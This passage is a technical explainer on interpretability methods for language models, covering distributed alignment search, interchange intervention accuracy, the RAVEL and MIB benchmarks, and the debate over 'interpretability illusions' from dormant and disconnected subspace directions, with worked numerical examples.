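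Such a patch can also carry over details of the examples. With one example in the base prompt, Wessel patched only the heads that seem to apply the rule. In Llama 3.1-8B, the patch raised accuracy on the ABA rule to 83% whether or not the source run used the same tokens. In Gemma, a source run with different tokens produced only 69% of the improvement, so the heads' outputs apparently contained both the rule and something specific to the tokens.

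The architecture determines which activations belong to a head, but not which coordinates to use within it. A head uses its attention weights to average value vectors from earlier tokens, and an output matrix W_O writes the result z to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, z has 64 coordinates. Multiplying the head's value matrix by any invertible matrix R and replacing W_O with W_O R⁻¹ can change every coordinate of z, but the head still writes the same vector. The coordinates of two heads generally can't be mixed in this way, because each head has its own attention weights.

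Wang and colleagues found that the outputs of the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. To separate the signals, they patched in the heads' whole outputs from sentences where they had changed one signal or both.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
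| from a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are logit differences after the patch, and they are close to 2.31p + 0.99n, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for the name signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. The choice of source sentences separates the two signals but does not identify which directions in the heads' outputs carry either one. Copying the position signal alone from an ordinary IOI sentence would require choosing a subspace of those outputs, and the architecture does not determine which one to choose.

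## Learned subspaces and distributed alignment search

Geiger and colleagues proposed learning the subspace instead of choosing it in advance. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from an algorithm that the network might implement. It then looks for a subspace in which swapping activations between runs changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

Earlier tests of this kind assumed that each variable of the algorithm occupies its own group of neurons, though there was little reason to expect this. Since the 1980s, some researchers had argued that a network can represent a concept as a pattern over many neurons, with each neuron belonging to several patterns. The number of possible groups also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large model has too many to test them all. Rotations, by contrast, vary continuously, so gradient descent can search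 through them.

### Training the rotation

DAS works as follows for an algorithm with one variable, V.

1. Choose a site whose activation has d coordinates, and a subspace size k. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R of size d × d.
2. Draw a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give V the value that it has for the source input. The algorithm's output is the counterfactual label.
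3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply both activations by R. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation, multiply by R⁻¹, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's output and the counterfactual label, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce it. The network's weights stay fixed.
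5. Repeat with other pairs of inputs.

In the notation of the general patch, Π = PPᵀ, where the columns of P are the first k rows of R. Rotating these k coordinates among themselves leaves Π unchanged, so DAS identifies a subspace but no particular directions within it. Some versions train only the k directions instead of the whole matrix, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can take its value from a different source run.

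### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score for a subspace is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of input pairs for which the network's output after the exchange at the site matches the algorithm's output after the exchange of V. A small change in R usually leaves IIA unchanged, so DAS trains on the cross-entropy, which varies smoothly with R.

One example is the small network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees. It adds its two hidden values and subtracts 1.8, and a positive result means true. The algorithm stores the two inputs separately and outputs their logical "and". Suppose we want to exchange the first input using a single direction at some angle to the first neuron's axis, and we test two pairs.

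- **Pair 1:** the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). The algorithm combines the source's first input, 1, with the base's second input, 1, and outputs true.
- **Pair 2:** the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (1, 1). The algorithm combines 1 with 0 and outputs false.

| Angle of the direction | Network's output, pair 1 | Network's output, pair 2 | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
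| 0° (the first neuron) | −0.26, false | −1.20, false | 50% |
| 20° | 0.08, true | −0.52, false | 100% |
| 30° | 0.14, true | −0.22, false | 100% |
| 45° | 0.08, true | 0.08, true | 50% |

The output depends only on the sum of the hidden values, so a patch at 45° copies everything that affects the output, including the second input. The correct direction is 20°, but 30° scores just as well on these two pairs. On a third pair, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), the algorithm outputs true, and the network gives 0.08 at 20° but −0.09 at 30°, so only 20° matches. An IIA of 100% is therefore weak evidence that a direction is correct unless the test pairs are varied enough to expose such errors.

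### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and output true if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, each recording whether one pair matches. DAS found subspaces for these variables with an IIA of up to 100%, while the best groups of neurons reached 60%. When they replaced a learned rotation with the closest neuron axes, the best IIA was 73%.

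They then returned to the task of inferring one sentence from another. Swapping whole vectors in BERT had matched the algorithm only within small sets of examples. In a BERT model that solved the task perfectly, DAS reached 100% at layer 9, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for the relation between the two nouns and another 256 for negation. These figures, like those for the equality task, are accuracies on the training pairs.

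In BERT, a second rotation trained inside the first subspace split the supposed relation variable into parts that represent the two words themselves, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT was apparently storing both words rather than their relation. The same test on the equality network stayed near the chance level of 50%, so its subspace seems to represent whether the objects match without storing what they are. A subspace can therefore score perfectly for one algorithm even when a more detailed description of it exists.

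### Boundless DAS on Alpaca

DAS requires the experimenter to choose k, the size of the subspace. Trying every k for a 1,024-dimensional vector would in principle take 1,024 training runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation.

It replaces the sharp cut after coordinate k with a soft mask. If a variable's block runs from boundary b₁ to boundary b₂, the mask value for coordinate i is

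σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The patched coordinate is a mixture of the source and base values, with the mask value as the source's share. With boundaries at 0 and 100 and β = 10, coordinate 90 takes 73% of its value from the source run and coordinate 110 takes 27%. Because these shares vary smoothly with the boundaries, gradient descent can move them. β shrinks during training, and at β = 1 the two shares are already above 99.9% and below 0.1%. For the final test, every mask value becomes 0 or 1. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses masks of this kind to learn the subspace size too.

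Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They instructed the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, then gave it a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly. They compared four algorithms that solve the task, at seven layers and at each token from the price onwards.

| What the algorithm stores | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
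|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| the interval itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Suppose the base prompt asks whether $5 is between $2 and $7, and the source prompt asks whether $1 is between $3 and $8. In the source prompt, $1 is below the lower limit, so copying the variable "above the lower limit" into the base run should change the answer from yes to no, even though $5 is within the base prompt's limits. IIA can be higher than task accuracy because an exchange sometimes moves the model into a state from which it answers better.

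The subspaces for the two boundary checks also worked on prompts outside the training set. After training with one fixed pair of limits, the IIA was 0.94 for those limits and 0.95 for a different pair. It was 0.83 both when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Where training found an alignment, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

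### Coordinates chosen for their effect

Wu and colleagues hold that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure in the model, though perhaps not the only one. A low IIA doesn't show that the structure is missing, because the search may have failed, the model may represent the variable in a highly non-linear way, or nobody may have thought of the right algorithm.

However, DAS chooses its coordinates to maximise the same behavioural effect that the experimenter then reports. In the Alpaca experiment, it adjusts a matrix of 16.8 million numbers to make the patch produce the desired answers. Testing on new pairs guards against memorisation, but the subspace was still chosen for moving the output towards the counterfactual label. Experimenters also usually report results for the best layer and token, and the Alpaca experiment used the best of three training runs. The size of the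 effect therefore partly reflects how well the search went, unlike the effect of patching along a direction fixed in advance.

IIA also leaves much of the algorithm untested. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. An intervention's effect may even run through a spurious pathway, a problem *Parasite Features* (2026) examines.

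Networks with random weights show how much the search can achieve when there is no learned mechanism to find. Geiger and colleagues trained rotations on untrained equality networks. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it did so when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. In a LLaMA-7B with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, against 66% for always giving the most frequent answer. It also found a subspace that made this network favour the tokens "dog" and "give". The alignments from the random network fell to 0% on the tests with changed prompts, which Alpaca's alignments had passed, and on a second random network. Transfer to new settings is therefore better evidence of a learned mechanism than a high score in the original setting.

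### Learned directions against fixed ones

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared DAS with simpler ways of finding a direction, using 29 tasks on English grammar. For example, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each patch exchanges a single direction in the residual stream between two such prompts. They measured the effect as the change in the logit difference between the source answer and the base answer, using the best token in each layer and averaging over layers.

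They also ran control tasks, which replace the two correct continuations with "dog" and "give" but keep the same grouping of sentences. The second column below gives the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. All figures are for Pythia-6.9B.

| Source of the direction | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| difference between the two groups' means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
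| first principal component (PCA) | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| random vector | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but after the correction it fell behind both the probe and the difference of means on average, and was ahead of the probe only in models with up to 70 million parameters. These two averages imply that DAS shifted the logit difference between "dog" and "give" by at least 7.5 on average at the sites where its real effect was largest. The probe and the difference of means learn only which sentences belong together, so they can't fit their direction to the output tokens. Arora and colleagues conclude that access to the model's outputs during training explains much of DAS's advantage.

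A large effect can also come from copying too much. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, therefore also score whether a patch leaves other attributes unchanged. In one example, the base prompt is about Paris and the source sentence is about Tokyo. Patching a feature for the continent should change the model's answer for Paris's continent from "Europe" to "Asia", but the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which it stays the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

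The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The table gives overall scores for Llama2-7B as percentages, each at its best layer. SAE features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

| What the patch exchanges | New entities | New prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
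| full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| subspace from an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| neurons chosen by a trained mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| neurons, trained on both goals | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS subspace, trained on both goals | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A patch that changed nothing would score about 50, since it would leave all the other attributes intact and never change the target. The first three rows are below that level. The last two rows come from versions whose training loss also penalises changes to other attributes. Ordinary DAS has no such penalty, and swapping the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Adding the penalty greatly reduced these side effects, but country remained hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude. All five supervised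 methods had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that these attributes are linked in the model itself.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested DAS on more tasks and models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One part of the benchmark tests how well each method locates a variable of a given algorithm. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

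| What the patch exchanges | Position of the answer | Answer token | Carried digit in addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 88 (99) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| neurons chosen by a trained mask | 66 (73) | 85 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| principal components, same kind of mask | 53 (74) | 84 (100) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| SAE features, same kind of mask | 58 (65) | 74 (94) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
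| full vector | 46 (68) | 68 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

The first column comes from simple multiple-choice questions about colours, the second from school science questions. For the answer token, the full vector reaches 100% at the best layer, so choosing coordinates cannot improve the score there. The full vector does worse at finding the position of the answer, because it also contains the answer. The carried digit is hard for every method, and in Gemma-2-2B the scores for it were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may represent it non-linearly.

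The masks in the middle rows are also trained using the algorithm's predictions, but they can only switch existing axes on or off. The gap between the first two rows, which ranges from 3 to 11 points when averaged over layers, is therefore a fairer measure of what rotation adds than the gap between DAS and the full vector. It still favours DAS somewhat, because DAS trains k numbers for each neuron and the mask trains only one. SAE features generally did no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues find DAS's lead unsurprising, since it is the only method compared that uses the algorithm to construct its features, and they treat its score as a target for methods that don't.

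They also used DAS to separate the two signals in GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads. They scored each method by the mean squared error between the patched model's logit difference and the one their algorithm predicts from the position and name signals. For position, the error was 2.45 with whole heads, 2.22 with selected neurons and 2.20 with DAS. For the name, it was 2.82, 2.35 and 2.08. Compared with selecting neurons, rotation helped isolate the name signal but made almost no difference for position.

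### Beyond rotations

A rotation can only find variables that lie in a linear subspace. Some entrants in a 2025 competition based on MIB used more flexible maps. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that used non-linear activation functions or MLPs in training were substantially better at locating variables.

More flexible maps also make a high score easier to get. Sutter and colleagues warned in 2025 that an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm, as *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) recounts. An IIA of 100% would then give no information about the particular network. Scores alone can't show whether the improvements in the competition arose because the models represent some variables non-linearly or because the new maps do more of the computation themselves.

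*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that distributed interchange interventions were introduced without a derivation of their form, and gives a formal account of them. While DAS searches for coordinates that fit a proposed algorithm, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts from a known abstraction and examines which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve it. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) presents statistical evaluations of causal claims that are designed to stay valid whenever the experimenter stops testing.

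*One mechanism for many mental spaces* uses only linear subspaces and compares each trained subspace with two baselines, a random subspace and a measure of how often the answer changes without the proposed mechanism. It counts only the margin above these baselines as evidence. It also tests predictions that a flexible fit alone would not be expected to meet, such as that a subspace trained on one type of context works on another, and that separate subspaces control what the model reports and how it reasons.

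## Subspace patches that work through a dormant pathway

A learned subspace can pass tests on new inputs even if the network doesn't use it in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues describe one way this happens. A patch along a single direction works only if the two runs differ along it and the later layers respond to it, but a direction can combine two unrelated parts that each supply one of these properties.

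One part is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but which no later computation uses, so changing its value leaves the output unchanged. The other is a dormant direction, which could change the output but hardly varies across the inputs studied, so copying its value from another run changes almost nothing. Patching along either direction alone has little or no effect, but patching along their sum can have a large one.

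Let d be a disconnected unit vector and r a dormant one perpendicular to it, and let v = (d + r)/√2. Write Δ for h_s − h_b, the difference between the runs. Since the runs don't differ along r, the patch reads vᵀΔ = dᵀΔ/√2. It adds this multiple of v to the base activation, and the later layers ignore the part along d. What reaches them is

½(dᵀΔ) r.

The patch uses a single vector but has the same effect as one that reads along d and writes along r. The effect is largest when the vector mixes d and r equally, because if v = d cos α + r sin α, the factor ½ becomes cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. The neuron axes in the earlier two-coordinate example were equal mixtures of this kind.

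### A network with three hidden neurons

The smallest example in the paper is a linear network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer is h = x w₁ with w₁ = (1, 0, 1), and the output is y = w₂ᵀh with w₂ = (0, 2, 1). The hidden activation is therefore (x, 0, x), and the output is 2·0 + x = x. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output.

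Now patch from a source run on x′ into a base run on x, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2.

1. The runs differ by h_s − h_b = (x′ − x)(1, 0, 1).
2. The inner product of this difference with v is (x′ − x)/√2.
3. Adding that multiple of v to (x, 0, x) gives ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x).
4. The output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

The table shows the case x = 1 and x′ = 5.

| Part copied from the source run | Patched activation | Output |
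|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third neuron at its base value and sets the second neuron to 2, although that neuron is 0 in every normal run. If we looked only at the output, we would conclude that this direction carries the input as well as the third neuron does.

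### The order of names in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in indirect object identification. In GPT-2 Small, the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use that signal. The layer-8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and the original study of the circuit had found no significant contribution from it.

They used DAS to train one direction in the 3,072 neurons of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Each patch ran between two prompts that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary", so a patch that carries over only the position signal should make the model avoid the wrong position and answer "John". The test sentences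 used a template, names, objects and places that did not occur in training.

For comparison, they computed a third direction without DAS, the gradient of the name movers' attention. This is the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts that attention from one name to the other.

The main figures in the table are percentage reductions in the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one. At 100% the average difference is zero, above 100% it favors the repeated name, and a negative figure means the patch increased the difference in favor of the right name. The figures in brackets are the percentage of prompts for which the patched model predicted the repeated name.

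| Direction | Patched in full | Without its disconnected part | Disconnected part alone | Whole state at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned, layer-8 MLP | 46.7 (4.2) | 13.5 (0.2) | 0 (0.0) | −8 (0.0) |
| learned, residual stream | 140.7 (74.8) | 127.5 (63.1) | 13.9 (0.4) | 123.6 (54.8) |
| gradient, residual stream | 111.5 (45.1) | 106.5 (40.6) | 2.2 (0.0) | 123.6 (54.8) |

The MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, yet copying all 3,072 neurons slightly increases it.

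### Removing the disconnected part

The third column of the table gives a test for dormant pathways. An MLP's neurons can affect the rest of the network only through its output matrix W_out, which here maps 3,072 neurons to 768 coordinates. Its null space, the set of directions that it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. Any direction v splits into a part v_null in the null space and a perpendicular part v_row. If a patch along v_row works about as well as one along v, v_null was not responsible for the effect. If the effect mostly disappears, v_null supplied the difference between the runs and v_row only transmitted it to the rest of the network.

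The reason is visible in the change that the patch makes to the MLP's output:

(v_nullᵀΔ + v_rowᵀΔ) W_out v_row.

The first term comes from a difference that the model normally discards. In the layer-8 MLP, v_null has length about 0.65 and v_row about 0.75. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, these lengths and the 13.5% in the table imply that the first term produces more than 80% of the effect.

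Other measurements support this. Activations for the two name orders differed much more along v_null than along v_row. In normal runs, the MLP's output varied little along the gradient direction, but after the patch, its value along that direction differed strongly between the two orders. An earlier blog post by the same researchers, *An interpretability illusion for activation patching* (2023), also reports patching the plane spanned by v_null and v_row. This plane contains v, but patching it writes the difference along each component back along that same component, so the first term vanishes. Patching the plane did not have the effect that patching v had.

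Training a larger subspace didn't solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%, but splitting each of its directions into its two parts and patching all the parts lowered the reduction to 17%. In the residual stream, the same procedure only changed the reduction from 190% to 200%.

The diagnostic is less exact in the residual stream, where no direction is disconnected from all later components. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the query matrices of the three main name movers mapped it to zero. The "disconnected" part of the learned direction still had an effect of 13.9%, so other components evidently read it. Two other findings support the learned direction. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors, and only the S-inhibition heads wrote different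 amounts along it for the two orders. The test does not explain why the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it.

### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a direction in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. Suppose an early head writes a signal along some direction of the residual stream, a later head reads it, and an MLP in between plays no part. The MLP's output matrix has full rank, so some combination of neurons can write along that direction, even if the MLP never does so on the task. The MLP also reads the residual stream, so its neurons vary with the signal. Three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the MLP's output, and the signal can probably be recovered from those dimensions too. The argument is partly heuristic because the MLP's nonlinear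 step could destroy the signal. In measurements on GPT-2 Small, this step mostly preserved the geometry on which the argument depends.

This does not depend on what the MLP has learned. To test that, they gave an MLP random weights, scaled to make its outputs as large as the real layer's. They used DAS to train a direction in its neurons, patched along it, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the direction found in the trained MLP. This suggests that a position between the two groups of heads is enough for DAS to succeed. It also supports the advice to run DAS in the residual stream, where no signal from an earlier component can bypass the patched vector at that token.

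### From patches to rank-one edits

The same mechanism may explain why ROME can rewrite facts in layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues first trained directions for pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Each patch copied an MLP activation's component along one direction from the last token of one subject to the last token of the other. Many patches changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

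Every such patch has an equivalent weight edit. At the patched token, the patch adds

Λ = (vᵀ(h_s − h_b)) W_out v

to the MLP's output. Replacing W_out by W_out + Λbᵀ adds Λ(bᵀh_b) at the same token, which is the same vector whenever bᵀh_b = 1. ROME's reading direction, C⁻¹h_b scaled to fit, satisfies this condition. Unlike the patch, the edit also acts at other tokens, but in their tests the two changed the model's answers by nearly the same amount.

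In the three-neuron network, the patch from 5 into 1 adds 4 to the output. If C is the identity matrix, b is (½, 0, ½), and the edit changes the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 3). The edited network outputs 5 for an input of 1, and the first neuron is now connected to the output. A rank-one edit can therefore make a layer's output depend on information in its neurons that the output matrix previously discarded.

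In the other direction, the equivalence is only approximate. A patch along a unit vector can't add enough to match a typical ROME edit, so Makelov and colleagues used a related intervention that subtracts (vᵀh)v from every activation h, with no limit on the length of v. They chose the part of v outside the null space to make the change in the layer's output point along ROME's writing direction. The null-space part doesn't affect that direction, so they used it to match ROME's reading direction. In layers 20 to 35, the intervention closely resembled the ROME edits in how far it raised the probability of the false answer and how much it changed the layer's output overall. Without the null-space part, the intervention's rewrite scores were all below 0.001.

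A successful edit therefore needs only a layer whose activations identify the subject and whose output matrix can write towards the new answer. An MLP can meet both conditions without helping to recall the fact. Tracing restores the layer's output from the source run, and for such an MLP this does little to recover the answer. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between tracing effects and editing success. Makelov and colleagues don't object to edits that use a dormant pathway, since an edit is supposed to change the model. Their comparison with ROME didn't include rephrased prompts or related facts, so the equivalence may not extend to those.

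### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions exist and will be common. They reject the word "illusion" and regard the directions as facts about distributed representations that interpretability methods should find.

Their main objection is that the diagnostic can reject a direction that everyone considers faithful. In the three-neuron network, they split the third neuron's axis, (0, 0, 1), into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching along the remainder raises the output only to 1.8, an increase 20% as large as the one from patching the neuron.

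This figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than a unit vector, whereas in the GPT-2 experiments it was rescaled to length 1. Rescaling removes the loss in this network, because the effect of a patch grows with the square of the vector's length. The rescaled remainder, (0, 2, 1)/√5, gives a patched activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues, however, write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger.

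The remainder of the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of the effect without rescaling, twice as much as the third neuron's, and all of it with rescaling. Neither version of the test singles out the third neuron, so the objection still holds in a different form. But this network has only one output, so everything outside the null space lies on a single line, and patching that line must carry over the whole effect. The test can distinguish more directions in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of coordinates.

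Wu and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect null-space parts. The activations that real inputs produce fill only part of the space, here the line through (1, 0, 1), and that part need not be perpendicular to the null space of the next layer. They argue that researchers should study variation within this set, and that interchange interventions stay within it by construction. The values a patch copies do come from this set, but the activations it creates can fall outside it. Patching the disputed direction gives (3, 2, 1) and patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), and neither lies on the line. Leaving the set of natural activations therefore doesn't distinguish the disputed direction from the faithful one either.

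They also dispute the measure, which is the percentage reduction in the logit difference. This can look large when little has changed. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, in a model that answers about 92% of the prompts correctly, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

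The original paper answers that several components share the position signal, and that three with an effect of this size would together flip the prediction. The reply's own results support this. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer-8 head separately, accuracy was 0% for every head, including two S-inhibition heads that help produce the signal. Low accuracy for one component therefore can't show that the component is irrelevant.

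Wu and colleagues also note that an activation can correlate strongly with a concept without affecting the output, so the spread of activations along v_null and v_row cannot establish a causal claim. This is a fair warning, but the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% comes from an intervention. Their criticism of the experiments on facts is more damaging, though it doesn't apply to the experiment on names. DAS learned each direction from one pair of facts and was tested on the same pair, so it could succeed by fitting an uninteresting algorithm that always returns the source prompt's answer. The direction would then probably fail on other facts.

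When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Both groups agree that the model doesn't handle name order in that layer, but they disagree about whether a patch there that shifts the logits counts as a misleading success.

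The blog post had already conceded that calling the effect an illusion "may be considered a judgment call". The version that Makelov and colleagues published at ICLR 2024 keeps the word "illusion", and Geiger, who co-authored the reply, is also an author of that version. In 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz still described the interpretation as disputed.

### What has to stay fixed

The choice of components matters most. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels for the three-neuron network are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer changes them. With (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3 as the new axes, the hidden values become x/√2, −3x/√6 and 0, and the output weights become √2, 0 and √3. The first new neuron, which is the "illusory" direction, now carries the input, the second is disconnected and the third is dormant. The old third neuron's axis is now a mixture of the disconnected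 and dormant axes. It has exchanged roles with the "illusory" direction, although the network still computes the same function.

Wu and colleagues make a similar point using another rotation. When the axes are (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), the network computes x − x + x. They consider it valid to say either that the first term carries the input or that the third does.

Suppose instead that the first two neurons belong to an MLP and the third is part of the residual stream, and that rotations may not mix the two. Copying the whole MLP from the run on 5 into the run on 1 now leaves the output at 1, while patching the direction (1, 1)/√2 inside it still gives 5. The output weights ignore the part of this direction along the first neuron's axis, and patching the remaining part, along the second, has no effect. Rotating the MLP's two neurons changes none of this, so the diagnosis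 no longer depends on the axes. Makelov and colleagues defend such boundaries by noting that attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work in the circuits studied so far.

Even with fixed components, the MLP might instead contain two real signals that cancel, since patching (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 4 and patching (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely in GPT-2 because strong features should rarely cancel almost exactly, and because it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating heads took part in the task. They admit that they have no general definition of the true explanation by which to judge another one illusory.

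The weights also have to stay fixed, because whether a direction is disconnected depends on the downstream weights. The rank-one edit above gave the first neuron a weight of 2, so patching that neuron would change the edited network's output.

Whether a direction is dormant also depends on the inputs. A direction that is dormant on prompts about two names may vary on other text, where the same MLP could use it in the ordinary way. With only one pair of prompts, every direction perpendicular to their difference is dormant, so DAS has a very large number of directions to exploit. This fits what Makelov and colleagues remark in the ICLR version, that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

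## How much of an effect comes from the choice of coordinates

In the experiment on the order of names, patching one learned direction of the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz investigate where excesses like this come from, measuring them against whole-state patching, which requires no training or choice of coordinates.

### What stays the same in all coordinates

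Whole-state patching gives the same result under any invertible change of coordinates φ, linear or not, because φ⁻¹(φ(h_s)) = h_s. Similarly, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* explains that if an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a model, it is also a causal abstraction of the same model rewritten in other invertible coordinates, as long as the interventions are rewritten too.

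At some sites, the effect of whole-state patching follows from the architecture. If we patch every position of a layer, using prompts of equal length, everything after that layer runs as in the source run. The same happens if we patch the last layer's output at the last token, a site Tanyel and Ayvaz call the readout. In both cases the logit difference changes by exactly T, the total effect of replacing the whole input.

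At other sites the effect has to be measured, and it can exceed T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and verb in sentences about films, the effect in Pythia-410M reached about 120% of T at layers 14 and 15. Mixing states from two runs can therefore move the output further than the full source run does.

### Why one direction can exceed the whole

Let Δ = h_s − h_b, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference at the site. Patching along a unit vector d adds d(dᵀΔ) to the activation, so its effect to first order is

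(wᵀd)(dᵀΔ) = dᵀ(wΔᵀ)d.

The average of this over pairs of prompts is dᵀMd, where M = sym E[wΔᵀ], E denotes that average, and sym A = ½(A + Aᵀ). Taking the symmetric part doesn't change the value, because dᵀAd = dᵀAᵀd. Tanyel and Ayvaz evaluate w halfway between the base and source activations, which makes the approximation more accurate for the whole state.

If d₁, …, d_D are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space, their effects sum to tr M, the sum of M's diagonal entries, which equals E[wᵀΔ], the first-order effect of whole-state patching. One direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the effects of the remaining directions sum to a negative number. The effect of a single direction can take any value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. For one pair of prompts, the largest eigenvalue is ½(wᵀΔ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖), which is greater than the whole-state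 effect wᵀΔ unless w and Δ point the same way.

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), then M has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0) and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207.

| Part copied from the source run | Change in the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| first axis | (1, 0) | 1 |
| second axis | (0, 0) | 0 |
| best direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| direction perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

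The two runs differ only in the first coordinate. The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w, so patching along it also raises the second coordinate by 0.354, which increases the output further. Patching along the perpendicular direction lowers the second coordinate by the same amount, so its effect is negative even though the network contains no second mechanism that works against the first.

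If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching only the direction halfway between w and Δ has an effect of ½. Makelov and colleagues described this combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

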